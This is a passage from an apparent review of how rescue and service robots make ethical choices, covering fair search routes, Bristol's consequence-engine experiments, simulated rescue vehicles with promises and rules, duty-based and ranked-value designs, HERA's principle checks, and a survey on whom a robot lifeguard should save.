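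Standard route planners could not optimise this kind of fairness directly, because they add up a score for each small area on the map. In a hypothetical city that is half young and half old, a robot that visits one entirely young district and one entirely old district finds a perfectly balanced group. But each district is as unbalanced as possible, so adding up the imbalances gives this route the worst possible score. When Brandão and colleagues tried such a sum in Oxford, the routes were about twice as far from the city's age distribution.

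A robot's goal can include distribution in several ways, and these can rank routes differently from a plain total. Suppose a city has 100 young and 100 old people. Route 1 finds 90 young and 10 old people, and route 2 finds 50 young and 45 old.

| Goal | Route 1 | Route 2 | Chosen route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most people | 100 | 95 | 1 |
| Do the best for the group found least | 10 | 45 | 2 |
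| Find the most people, but at least 20 from each group | fails | 95 | 2 |
| Give each extra person found in a group less weight (sum of square roots) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 2 |

Equal numbers can also be a bad goal. When the researchers required the drone to find as many men as women, it found fewer of both than when it only had to match the city's proportions. Even matching those proportions may be wrong in a disaster, where an accepted principle is to help those most at risk first. If older people are in more danger, a route that finds them only in proportion to their numbers may still neglect them. Correcting for one characteristic also doesn't correct for others. Routes optimised for ethnicity were still biased by age and gender.

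The score for the four-legged robot could produce similar biases. Its travel penalty favours people near the starting point, as the search around the fire station did. The terrain penalty may be worse, because poorly built housing is more likely to collapse, and its residents would lose points for the rubble that makes them need help.

Hiding personal characteristics from the robot would not solve this, although it can help when a program uses them directly. In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked older OpenAI models to choose which of two equally distant office workers a robot should bring a document to. The models consistently chose a 55-year-old American woman over a 25-year-old Asian man, and randomising these details made the choices more even. But the thorough search in Oxford missed older people because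 of where they lived, without ever using anyone's age. To correct for that, a planner would need to know residents' ages, or at least which districts older people live in.

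## Predicting harm by simulating what happens next

The scores in the previous section describe a corridor or room as it is now. They do not predict how the robot's possible actions would affect a particular person. The roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues in Bristol built robots that make such predictions by simulation. Before acting, the robot tries each possible action in a virtual copy of its surroundings, predicts where it and any nearby people would end up, and rates the danger to each. These early results, from 2014 to 2019, all come from laboratory experiments in which other robots stood in for people.

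### Danger to a person under an action

Suppose two people are each two metres from a hole, one walking towards it and the other away. A danger score based on distance would be the same for both, but a simulation of the next few seconds would show that the first person is in more danger. It can also show how the robot's own choices change the danger. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) gives an example in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. It uses a danger value of 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a probably fatal fall.

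| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | the robot bumps into the person before the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | the person falls in |

The robot then picks an action that is safe for itself if the person is equally safe whatever it does. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the person, which here is the collision. Doing nothing also counts as a choice with consequences, since standing still scores 10 for the person. Winfield and colleagues note that this rule resembles the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction.

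An equally weighted sum of the two danger columns would also favour the collision, with 8 points against 10 for standing still. But if the designer had rated a collision as 6, its total would be 12, and a robot that minimised the sum would let the person fall. The rule would still choose the collision, because it does not weigh the person's safety against the robot's. A drawback is that the robot would drive into the hole to spare someone a gentle bump, even if other people were waiting for its help.

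The robot in the experiments only approximated this rule. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) reports that the robot used a weighted sum, with weights that put human safety first. The sum covered how close each action took the robot to its goal, whether the robot or a person would be in danger, and how close the robot would get to the people. Simulation can therefore supply predicted features for a weighted sum.

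### The loop

Winfield and colleagues call the simulating part of the robot a consequence engine. It runs alongside the ordinary controller and goes through these steps:

1. Cameras above the arena supply the position and heading of every robot.
2. The engine takes a list of about 30 possible actions, each a move to a point on a grid around the hole and the goal.
3. For each action, it simulates the next ten seconds, assuming that everyone else continues in a straight line at the same speed.
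4. It gives each action danger values for the robot and for the others.
5. The controller carries out the action with the best result.
6. Half a second later, the engine starts again from the new positions, without any memory of its last choice.

Computing time limits how many actions a robot can compare and how far ahead it can simulate each one. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could cover 300 simulated seconds in each half-second cycle, enough to simulate 30 actions ten seconds ahead. Looking 30 seconds ahead would have left time for only ten actions, and looking five minutes ahead for only one. Computers are faster now, but simulating fire and smoke in a building takes far more computation than simulating a few small robots on a flat floor.

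### One person and a hole

The first experiments used small wheeled robots in a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second robot stood in for the human. It could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it, but it steered away from obstacles.

On its own, the ethical robot went round the hole every time. When the second robot headed for the hole, the ethical robot left its route and cut in front of the other robot, which swerved away. The ethical robot then continued to its goal. This worked in every run, although Winfield and colleagues do not state how many runs they did.

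The experiment showed that a simple robot can predict harm and act on the prediction in real time, but the conditions were much easier than in a real rescue. The researchers programmed the hole's position into the simulation, which ran on a laptop, and the overhead cameras avoided the detection errors that a robot would make in a smoky building. The stand-in also swerved every time, whereas a person running through smoke might trip over the robot.

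### Two people and no rule about whom to save

In a third set of trials, two stand-ins headed for the hole from equal distances. Winfield and colleagues deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between them, because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis and not be an engineering decision. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) gives the results of the 33 runs:

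| Stand-ins saved | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

The robot had time to save at least one stand-in, but it often failed because it started towards one and then turned to the other. When it did save one, this was usually due to chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly before the other.

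A robot that switches targets partway through a rescue can end up saving no one. Suppose two people will each reach a hole in 8 seconds, and a robot halfway between them needs 5 seconds to reach either. If it keeps going towards one, it saves that person. If it turns round after 2 seconds, it is 7 seconds away from the other person and arrives at second 9, when both have fallen.

The engine's lack of memory caused this problem, but it helped in the trials with one stand-in. Robots do not drive in perfectly straight lines, and starting afresh every half second corrected the prediction before the error grew. When two stand-ins had equal claims, however, starting afresh let tiny changes in position reverse the choice.

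Few ethicists would defend saving nobody when one rescue is possible, though it is reasonable to let them decide whom to save. Even picking a victim at random would have done better than switching between victims, provided the robot stuck to its choice. Another way to prevent switching is to commit the robot to an assigned victim, which the next section discusses.

### The humanoid version

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the same idea to two small humanoid NAO robots. One robot considered at most five actions: going to either of two fixed locations, one of them dangerous, or to one of three points on the other robot's predicted path. It guessed where the other robot was going from the direction that robot's head was pointing.

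A formula converted the predicted final distance from the dangerous location, d, into a safety value between 0 and 1:

safety = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

With d in metres, safety is 0.08 at the dangerous location, 0.50 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at 50 centimetres. If the human's safety under an action was 0.75 or less (within about 36 centimetres of the danger), the action's score depended only on the human's safety. Above 0.75, the score depended on the robot's own safety and on whether the robot obeyed any order. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the numbers in the formula arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar behaviour.

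The robot went through four experiments of five trials each. Without orders or anyone to protect, it avoided the dangerous location. When the stand-in ordered it to go there, it went. When the stand-in walked towards danger, the robot blocked its path, even if this meant postponing an order.

The robot changed its plan only if the best action scored at least 0.2 more than the next best. This margin was intended to prevent needless switching, but the robot still dithered. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes five trials in which a robot running the same code faced two endangered stand-ins. In three, it first moved towards one and then turned to the other. Dithering need not prevent a rescue if the robot is fast enough. A video caption in *Could we make a moral machine?* (Winfield, 2016) says that "our indecisive robot can save them both".

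### An ethical layer that can be checked

A single score makes it hard to see why a robot chose an action, and hard to prove that it will always respect certain priorities. In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, therefore put the ethical decision in a separate layer and replaced the score with a ranking. The layer compares two plans on these criteria in order, moving to the next only when the plans tie:

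1. how far the human stays from danger;
2. how close the robot gets to a goal that a human has ordered;
3. how far the robot stays from danger;
4. how long the robot can wait at the meeting point or, if the human is already close to danger, how short its walk is.

Two plans tie on human safety if both keep the human at least 1.5 metres from danger. If both bring the human closer than that, a difference of one centimetre outweighs everything lower on the list, including the loss of the robot. With this ranking, the designer doesn't have to decide how much one goal counts against another, but still has to choose the thresholds.

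If every plan from the ordinary controller endangers the human, the layer generates three more, each with the robot intercepting the human at a different point. It also logs the options, predictions and comparisons so an investigator can later reconstruct a decision.

The researchers demonstrated the layer in five experiments with NAO robots, four of which repeated the earlier tests. Previously, errors in predicted walking times had made the robot approach the human from the side. The fifth experiment added waiting time as a criterion, and the robot reached the human's path in time to block it. However, it stopped the human much closer to danger than before, and the researchers had also reduced the safety threshold to 1 metre for this test.

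They then used a model checker, a program that tries every possible combination of inputs, to prove that the layer followed the intended order of priorities. With two plans, each proof took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states of the program. With three plans, the researchers gave up after a week. They succeeded only after adding assumptions that ruled out inconsistent comparisons. Each proof took about three days and covered 1.7 million states.

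Bremner and colleagues consider three plans sufficient because the layer generates three of its own, although it compared five in the rescue experiments. The result probably extends to five, since the layer compares plans in pairs, but the model checker did not prove this.

A proof of this kind covers only the robot's decision given its predictions, so a person can still come to harm. In an earlier check, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the hole experiment on a grid of 25 squares. They proved that a person never fell in if the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. But one of the two simulated people still had a 72 per cent chance of falling in, because the hole lay between that person and the robot.

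A proof also cannot show that the priorities are sensible. The 2015 version adds up the danger values of all the humans affected. With the values from the first example, bumping into three people at low speed scores 12 and one fatal fall scores 10, so the robot would let one person die to avoid bumping into three.

### Where the predictions fail

The consequence engine predicts one straight path for each person, but people in a burning building may crawl along a wall, turn back for a colleague or freeze. If someone has a 30 per cent chance of turning towards a hole with a danger score of 10, the engine simulates only the more likely path and calculates a danger of 0, although the expected danger is 0.3 × 10 = 3.

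Predictions can also go wrong when the other party is predicting the robot's behaviour in turn. Winfield (2018) describes a test in which two robots with consequence engines approached each other, each assuming that the other would go straight on. In one of five runs, both turned into each other's path, as two people sometimes do on a pavement, before passing.

The engine also evaluates only one action at a time. Dennis and colleagues point out that it cannot detect when a harmless action now will leave only harmful ones later. A rescue robot might enter a safe room without predicting that it will then block the only exit. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes judging whole courses of behaviour instead, and keeping a running total of how far the robot has departed from acceptable conduct.

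Some harms have little to do with where people end up. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, argue that simulation is a poor way to predict threats to a person's autonomy, and that a robot may need to find out what people want before it intervenes. A simulation engine cannot distinguish a father going back into a burning house for his child from someone walking into danger by mistake.

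In one variant of the Bristol robots, the ethical robot calls out "danger!", and if the other robot replies "ok, understood", it reclassifies that robot from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and stops intervening. This respects an informed choice, and someone who cannot answer still gets help. But the reply doesn't guarantee understanding, since a person confused by smoke might say the words and keep walking towards the hole.

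### Work since 2025

Looking back on these experiments in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) states that no ethical robots are in real-world use and that none are likely for some years. Research on checkable decisions continues. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), for example, recommends a similar kind of decision program and the same model checker.

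Other researchers are testing whether large AI models can foresee harm without a hand-built simulator. Such a model could recognise dangers that nobody programmed, whereas the Bristol robots relied on their designers to mark dangerous locations. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models written scenarios based on hospital injury reports. Three leading models identified the most likely injury in 92 per cent of cases on average. The highest score was only 74 per cent when models had to predict how a given action would change the risk, as a consequence engine must.

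Given short generated videos of accidents, the models also estimated the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. The best model was wrong by about 0.75 seconds on average. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) presents a larger test, with 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about a sequence of events. The test distinguishes between situations a robot can recover from by itself and situations that need a human. This distinction offers a different basis from the allocation threshold for handing over a decision, because it depends on what the robot can put right rather than on how grave people find the choice.

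## Rules, reasons and promises alongside the sum

A robot sent to rescue one person will often pass others on the way. A simulation of the next few minutes can predict who would survive if the robot stopped to help, but it cannot determine whether the person the robot was sent for has a special claim to be rescued. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compared five designs for handling this choice, using simulated robots that differed only in their rules for departing from instructions.

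### Five robots, each with an assigned victim

The robots are rescue vehicles on a grid. Each has room for two people and takes them to a safe haven in one corner. The user assigns each robot one victim, but others are waiting too. Some squares belong to hazard zones, which represent dangers such as fire, flooding or unstable structures. A robot can drive through these zones, but doing so breaks a rule.

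| Design | Name in the paper | Helps others on the way | Avoids hazard zones | Protects the assigned rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Amoral | no | no | no |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | yes | no | no |
| Rule-following | Deontic | no | yes | no |
| Combined | Utilitarian-Deontic | yes | yes | no |
| Dutiful | Dutiful | yes | yes | yes |

In the paper's example, the user sends the robot to a victim called John. The obedient robot drives straight to him through the hazards, and the rule-following robot goes around them. The utilitarian robot turns aside to pick up another victim, Sheila, and the combined robot does the same by a hazard-free route. Both reach John too late. The dutiful robot calculates that stopping for Sheila would make it too late for John, so it drives past her. Once John is on board, it picks up a third victim, Max.

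### How the robots value a pickup

The three robots that help others use a weighted sum to judge the state of the mission:

U = (100 × people rescued) + (50 × people on board) − (100 × deaths) − hazard exposure − time

A person counts as rescued on reaching the safe haven. While a robot is driving and has a free place, it checks for other victims waiting within five squares. It calculates what U would be just after picking one of them up, and compares this with U now. The conditions for making the detour are:

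- Utilitarian: U would be higher after the pickup.
- Combined: U would be higher, and the victim is not in a hazard zone.
- Dutiful: both of these conditions hold, and the robot could still reach the assigned victim in time.

Suppose a victim is five steps away over safe ground. The pickup adds 50 points for a person on board and costs 5 points for time, so the utility U rises by 45 and the robot accepts. Hazards on the way rarely change this decision. In one version of the simulation, each hazardous square takes six units of time instead of one. If four of the five squares are hazardous, and exposure costs one point per square, the gain is still 50 − 25 − 4 = 21. In practice, the utilitarian robot therefore picks up almost anyone it finds within five squares.

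The penalty for deaths does not make it more selective. Every victim has the same deadline, 45 time units after the start, so if the robot reaches a nearby victim before then, the state just after the pickup contains no new deaths. The assigned victim may die 20 time units later because of the detour, but the calculation stops before then.

The paper describes the utilitarian robot as willing to enter hazard zones to help others, but under its written rule the robot skips any victim who is inside one. These are consistent only if the robot crosses hazards to reach people outside them. The restriction does not come from the utility function. Even if all five squares were hazardous, a pickup would gain 50 − 30 − 5 = 15 points, so a robot that followed the function alone would go in.

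### What happened in 1,000 scenarios

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues generated 1,000 random scenarios on a 20-by-20 grid, each with five victims and five hazard zones of 4 by 4 squares. They ran every design both with and without the extra time for hazardous squares. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot rescued its assigned victim.

| Design | Hazards cost extra time | Hazards cost no extra time |
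|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 72.6% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Rule-following | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Combined | also low | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

With 1,000 runs, the margin of error on a figure of 81 per cent is about 2.4 percentage points. The dutiful and rule-following robots were therefore equally good at rescuing the assigned victim. The gap between the dutiful and combined robots is far too large to be due to chance.

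When hazards cost time, the rule-following robot did better than the obedient one, even though the obedient robot's only goal was to reach its assigned victim. The obedient robot took the shorter route straight across hazard zones and arrived later, because crossing a zone takes 4 × 6 = 24 time units, while going round it usually adds no more than four steps.

Without the extra cost, the obedient robot never failed. The two most distant squares on the grid are 38 steps apart, so it could always arrive within 45. The rule-following robot still lost 18.9 per cent of its assigned victims. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues do not report where these victims were, but nearly all of them were probably inside a hazard zone, where the rule did not allow the robot to go. Five such zones cover 20 per cent of the grid if they do not overlap, and about 18 per cent on average if overlap is allowed.

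The combined robot's results fit this explanation. Adding the hazard rule to the utilitarian robot lowered its share of assigned rescues from 63.3 to 50.7 per cent, also a fall of about a fifth.

The hazard rule is a hard constraint, but in this condition it protected nothing that the simulation measured, because entering a hazard zone caused no damage, injury or delay. A real fire service might have good reasons for such a rule, such as protecting passengers already on board. But following the rule means leaving behind the people in the most dangerous places, and a score of zero rule violations does not show this.

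### Was it the promise or the foresight?

The dutiful robot also rescued more people in total. When hazards added no extra time, it rescued an average of 1.540 people per run, compared with 1.361 for the combined robot. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues attribute this advantage to the dutiful robot's commitment to its assigned victim, which they consider a separate dimension of moral behaviour.

Subtracting the assigned victims from these totals gives a more detailed picture:

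| | Assigned victims per run | Other victims per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 0.507 | 0.854 | 1.361 |
| Dutiful | 0.811 | 0.729 | 1.540 |

The dutiful robot rescued many more of the assigned victims and slightly fewer of the others. A commitment should have this effect, but the two designs also differ in two other ways.

One is foresight. The dutiful robot has to look beyond the next pickup to check whether it can still reach the assigned victim, which the combined robot never does. The other is a limit in the program that allows the dutiful robot only one extra rescue per mission. Because the vehicle holds two people, this limit always keeps a place free for the assigned victim. The combined robot can fill both places with people it meets on the way and have no room for the assigned victim when it arrives.

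An invented case helps separate foresight from commitment. The clock is at 20 and the assigned victim is 22 steps away, so the robot would arrive at 42, just in time. Another victim is 5 steps away in a different direction, and 25 steps from the assigned victim. If the robot goes to the nearer victim first, it reaches the assigned victim at 50, which is too late. The combined robot calculates that the detour gains 45 points and takes it.

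Calculating U for the whole mission would not alone protect the assigned victim when saving one person means letting another die. The robot would count one rescue and one death whichever victim it chose, so the two people would contribute 100 − 100 = 0 to U and the choice would depend only on time and hazards. If the nearer victim made for a shorter mission, the robot would still abandon the person it was sent to save.

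Foresight would help in other cases. Sometimes a robot can save both people by collecting the assigned victim first and the other on the way back, and a robot that planned the whole mission would find that order. Without any promise, it might well match or even exceed the dutiful robot's total of 1.540, since it could choose whichever two people were easiest to save, but it would probably not match the 81.1 per cent of assigned rescues.

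The promise is therefore a plausible explanation for which victims the dutiful robot saved, but a weak one for how many. Running two more designs on the same 1,000 scenarios would test this. One is a combined robot that plans whole missions, and the other is a robot that makes at most one extra rescue before collecting the assigned victim.

### What a promise should be worth

The dutiful robot treats its promise as a hard constraint. A larger vehicle with the same rule would drive past three people if stopping for them meant losing the assigned victim, which many people would find wrong.

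A designer could instead give the promise a weight, by subtracting w points from U whenever the robot fails its assigned victim. The table compares whole missions, ignoring time and hazards:

| Others the robot could save instead | U if it keeps the promise | U if it breaks the promise | Keeps the promise if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 100 − 100 − w | w is above 0 |
| 2 | 100 − 200 = −100 | 200 − 100 − w | w is above 200 |
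| 3 | 100 − 300 = −200 | 300 − 100 − w | w is above 400 |

When w is 100, the robot keeps its promise if only one other life is at stake and breaks it to save two. This seems closer to what a sensible rescuer would do, but the designer has to choose one more exchange rate.

The right value depends on who is relying on the robot. If a crew is counting on a promise, as in the stairwell example in the introduction, breaking it can lead to more deaths than the robot accounts for. The simulation has no crew, so it measures how often each design keeps its promise but not the harm caused by breaking it.

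A promise can also matter after something else has outweighed it. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, discuss a person who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and then sees a drowning child. The person should obviously save the child, but the promise remains a reason, which explains why they should apologise to the friend afterwards. Knoks and Slavkovik expect reasons to come in different kinds, which would mean that a program cannot always treat them as numbers to add up.

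A rescue robot that leaves its assigned victim to save three others should tell the crew at once, so that someone else can go to that victim. This message is the robot's equivalent of an apology. The rules in the five-robot study change the robot's list of tasks but do not require it to tell anyone.

### Duties with priorities

A robot can also keep its reasons separate from the start. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a simulated delivery robot that does this. It carries a package over a narrow bridge across a river. People sometimes fall into the water, and the robot may knock someone in if it collides with them on the bridge.

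The robot chooses each move as follows:

1. The simulation reports the morally relevant facts, such as "someone is in the water".
2. Rules connect each fact to a duty. A person in the water creates a duty to rescue, and a person on the bridge creates a duty not to push.
3. The robot checks whether any single move satisfies all its current duties.
4. If no move does, it follows the duty with the higher priority. If it has not learned which duty that is, it picks one at random.
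5. A duty to rescue hands control to a neural network trained for rescues. If the only duty is not to push, the robot continues its delivery, but a filter blocks moves that another network predicts would knock someone off the bridge.

The robot starts with no rules and learns them from a "moral judge". When the judge objects to a move, it names the duty the robot should have followed and the fact that made that duty apply. The robot adds this rule and ranks it above the ones it had acted on. Dargasz eventually wants people to act as the judge, but in the experiments the judge was a program that already contained both duties and gave priority to rescue.

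In the main test, the robot repeated the task 1,000 times on a 7-by-7 grid. Dargasz compared this robot with one trained on a weighted sum of rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing.

| | Reason-based robot | Robot trained on a sum |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Runs with a successful rescue | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |

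The reason-based robot pushed someone in exactly the 44 runs where its two duties conflicted, so it followed its priorities faithfully. But the robot trained on a sum rescued everyone without pushing anybody, because it had learned that it had time to wait for the person on the bridge to move on.

The reason-based robot could not discover this because of how it defines a conflict. It equates the duty to rescue with the next move from its rescue network, which is designed to get people out as quickly as possible, so waiting even one step counts as breaking the duty. If the duty were defined as reaching the person before they drown, most or all of the 44 conflicts might disappear.

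Dargasz argues that the other robot succeeded partly because it learned the peculiarities of one map. It went to the place where a person would later fall in and waited there. It therefore had more rescues to make than the reason-based robot, which had often finished its delivery, ending the run, before anyone fell. In the real world, nobody knows in advance where people will fall or how long they will stay afloat. Dargasz considers it reasonable to put rescue first when the time left is unknown.

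This criticism of the robot trained on a sum is fair, but it does not justify ignoring time altogether. In another test, Dargasz started every run with the two duties in conflict and made drowning a matter of chance, with a collision pushing the other person into the water half the time.

| Chance of drowning per step | Rescues in 1,000 runs | People pushed in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
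| 11% | 719 | 458 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

At a drowning risk of 10 per cent, waiting one step would have lowered the rescue rate from about 76 per cent to about 68 per cent (0.9 × 76). If one step was enough to clear the bridge, the robot could have avoided about 46 pushes per 100 runs but would have made about 8 fewer rescues. A fixed priority cannot reflect this trade-off. Dargasz acknowledges the limitation and proposes letting expected outcomes influence the priorities in future versions.

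A fixed priority has the advantage of being predictable. A robot trained on a sum might change its behaviour when the drowning risk rises from 10 to 11 per cent, because the total for one action overtakes the total for another, while the reason-based robot continues to put rescue first.

A robot can also identify the right duty but be unable to carry it out. Dargasz trained both robots on a map where people fell into the water at one spot, and then changed where they fell. The reason-based robot succeeded in 99 of 396 runs with someone in the water, and the other in 61 of 791. The reason-based robot needed only a new rescue network to recover. For the other, Dargasz had to recalculate the weight given to moral rewards and retrain the whole robot.

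Separate parts can also interfere with each other. In one test, a person stood permanently on one of two bridges. The robot had trained without the filter that prevents pushing and had learned a delivery route across the occupied bridge. With the filter on, it kept trying to enter that bridge and delivered none of 1,000 packages. After training with the filter on, it used the other bridge and delivered them all.

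### Values in order

Dargasz ranks duties against each other but puts every duty before the delivery. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) rank the robot's goals together with its values, and the position of the goals depends on their urgency.

Their example is a hospital robot that delivers blood and finds people blocking its way. It can ask them to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which annoys them and is dangerous near an operating theatre. Far from the theatre, the two plans compare as follows:

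| | Ask | Sound the horn |
|---|---|---|
| Never does anything dangerous | yes | yes |
| Never annoys anyone | yes | no |
| Reaches its destination | yes | yes |
| Arrives without delay | no | yes |

The robot compares the plans one level at a time and stops at the first level where one plan is better. Safety ranks first, and both plans are safe. On a routine delivery, avoiding annoyance ranks second and the goals rank last, so the robot asks. On an urgent delivery to an operation in progress, the goals rank above avoiding annoyance, so the robot sounds the horn. Near the theatre it asks even when the delivery is urgent, because safety still ranks first.

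Grandi and colleagues use the term "degree of morality" for the setting that determines where the robot's goals rank. They recommend limiting its range so that goals can never rank above safety. With the same method, a search-and-rescue robot could wait for the key to a locked door during a routine search, but break the door down if someone behind it was calling for help.

The ranking makes decisions easy to explain because one value, or one set of values at the same level, always settles the choice between two plans. Its main weakness is that the robot either satisfies a value or does not, so one death breaks a value such as "nobody dies" just as much as ten deaths do.

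A designer can partly avoid this by writing a separate value for each person. Suppose a robot can save either Ana or both Ben and Carla, and each person's survival is a value at the same level. Grandi and colleagues define two ways of comparing the plans. One counts the values each plan satisfies, and chooses Ben and Carla by two to one. The other prefers a plan only if it satisfies everything the alternative does and something more. Neither plan saves everyone the other does, so this method does not choose between them. The designer still has to decide whether the number of people saved matters, as with a weighted sum.

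The method also assumes that the robot knows its surroundings and that the result of every action is certain, neither of which holds in a burning building. Comparing two given plans is fast, but finding out whether a better one exists is as hard as classical planning, where the time needed can grow enormously with the size of the problem. Grandi and colleagues had not yet tried the method on a robot.

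### Checking an action against several principles

The HERA software does not settle on a single way of judging actions. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe how it checks each action against several ethical principles. For each situation, a designer writes a model of the possible actions, what each would cause, how good or bad the results are and what the robot intends. Three of the principles are:

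- Utilitarian: no other action has a higher total value.
- Pareto: no other action is better in some respect without being worse in any.
- Double effect: the action is not bad in itself, the robot intends some good and no harm, the harm is not a means to the good, and the good outweighs the harm.

In one test case, an overloaded boat will sink unless the crew throws the heaviest of four people overboard. All three principles permit this, because that person would drown anyway and the other three survive. The principles disagree about a care robot that lies to an old man to get him to exercise. Two permit the lie, but double effect forbids it because the man's false belief, which is bad, is the means to better health.

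The bridge is another example. Suppose the robot can save a drowning person only by knocking someone else into the water, who will then die. If each survival is worth 1 and each death −1, the total is 1 − 1 = 0, so double effect forbids the rescue, while the other two principles permit it. If the robot would save two drowning people instead of one, the total is 2 − 1 = 1, and all three principles permit the rescue.

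These verdicts depend on which options the designer includes. If the robot could wait one step and save everyone, the utilitarian and Pareto principles would forbid knocking anyone off the bridge. Leaving the option to wait out of the model creates an unnecessary dilemma.

A rescue usually takes many actions, so its ethics must be judged across the whole plan. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, extended ethical principles from single actions to whole plans. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, by Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), then changed the planning problem so that the planner returns only plans that a chosen principle permits. Users can ask why the robot prefers its plan to another, and a user study suggested that the answers help people understand the robot's principles.

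One of these principles, do no harm, is a poor fit for rescue because it forbids a plan only if the plan itself causes something bad. If a runaway train will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, the principle permits doing nothing, because the five were already in danger. By the same reasoning, it would permit a rescue robot never to leave the fire engine. The Bristol robots avoided this problem by treating standing still as one of the actions to compare.

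### When every option breaks a rule

A robot might have two rules, never to enter a hazard zone and never to abandon the person it was sent to rescue. If that person is inside a hazard zone, the robot must break one of the rules.

The dutiful robot stays out, and it may then fail other people too, because it helps them only if it can still complete the assigned rescue. If this check takes the hazard rule into account, it always fails, and a promise the robot cannot keep makes it drive past people it could save. If the check considers only distance, the robot can still help someone else. The paper does not specify which check the program used. A simple remedy would be to release the robot from its promise and alert the crew once the rescue has become impossible.

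The reason-based robot follows whichever duty has priority. If the judge has not yet ranked the two duties, the robot picks one at random, which is meant to prevent it from doing nothing. But in the published procedure it picks again at every step. Unless it kept to its first choice, a robot waiting at the edge of the hazard zone would have a 7 in 8 chance of going in within three steps, and it could turn round halfway, as the Bristol robots did between two victims.

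When two rules conflict, a robot with ranked values breaks the lower-ranked one. If the two rank equally, the ranking may permit either plan, and the designer needs a tiebreaker.

HERA can forbid every available action. Lindner and colleagues show this with a deliberately absurd case in which a robot must either kill three people or bake them a cake, and is unsure which is good. If both are bad, the principle of double effect forbids both, even though baking a cake is far less bad. The utilitarian principle permits baking the cake. Krarup and colleagues' planner returns no plan when it finds none that is permissible. At a real fire, the robot would then need some default behaviour, and standing still would break the rule against abandoning the victim.

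| Approach | What designers must supply | What happens when every option breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dutiful robot | utility weights, a hazard rule, a test of whether the assigned rescue is still possible | the hazard rule always wins |
| Reason-based robot | recognisable facts, training for each duty, a judge to teach duties and priorities | the higher duty wins, or chance decides if there is no ranking |
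| Ranked values | values written in logic, their order, the effects of every action | the robot breaks the lower value, but equal values may leave a tie |
| HERA | a causal model of each situation, with values and intentions, and a choice of principles | some principles may forbid every option |

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot should also hesitate and ask people when its principles disagree. This would send different decisions to humans than the allocation threshold used with the simulated firefighting robots, which depends on how grave people find a situation. For example, rescuing a trapped child from a cool room is grave but breaks no rule, whereas a minor delivery can involve a conflict. A robot could use both signals, but checking for conflicts takes time. Grandi and colleagues proved that checking whether any plan satisfies all of a robot's values is, in general, as hard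 as classical planning, so a robot in a burning building might have to call its operator before it knows whether there is a conflict.

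## What the public and rescue workers want such a robot to consider

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the weights, duties and priorities that these designs depend on. They could also ask the people a robot might rescue, or the crews who would work beside it. Researchers have mostly asked the public whom a robot should save, while rescue workers have talked more about how robots would affect their work.

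### One innocent victim or two drunk ones

Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, asked people to judge a lifeguard's decision. In the scenario, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three fall into the water and drift apart. The lifeguard, who is either a human or a robot, has time to save the fisherman or the two motorboaters, but not all three.

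The lifeguard always rescues someone, whereas many earlier studies compared sacrificing one person with standing by while several died. In those studies, participants who seemed to prefer robots that save more people might instead have disliked robots that do nothing.

The research consisted of seven experiments with 3,752 participants and a web survey, reported as an eighth experiment. In the first, 216 people recruited through Finnish student mailing lists rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they approved of a lifeguard saving the fisherman or the motorboaters. When the lifeguard was a robot, they approved of saving the fisherman 1.01 points more than of saving the motorboaters. For a human lifeguard the gap was 0.31 points, which could easily be due to chance.

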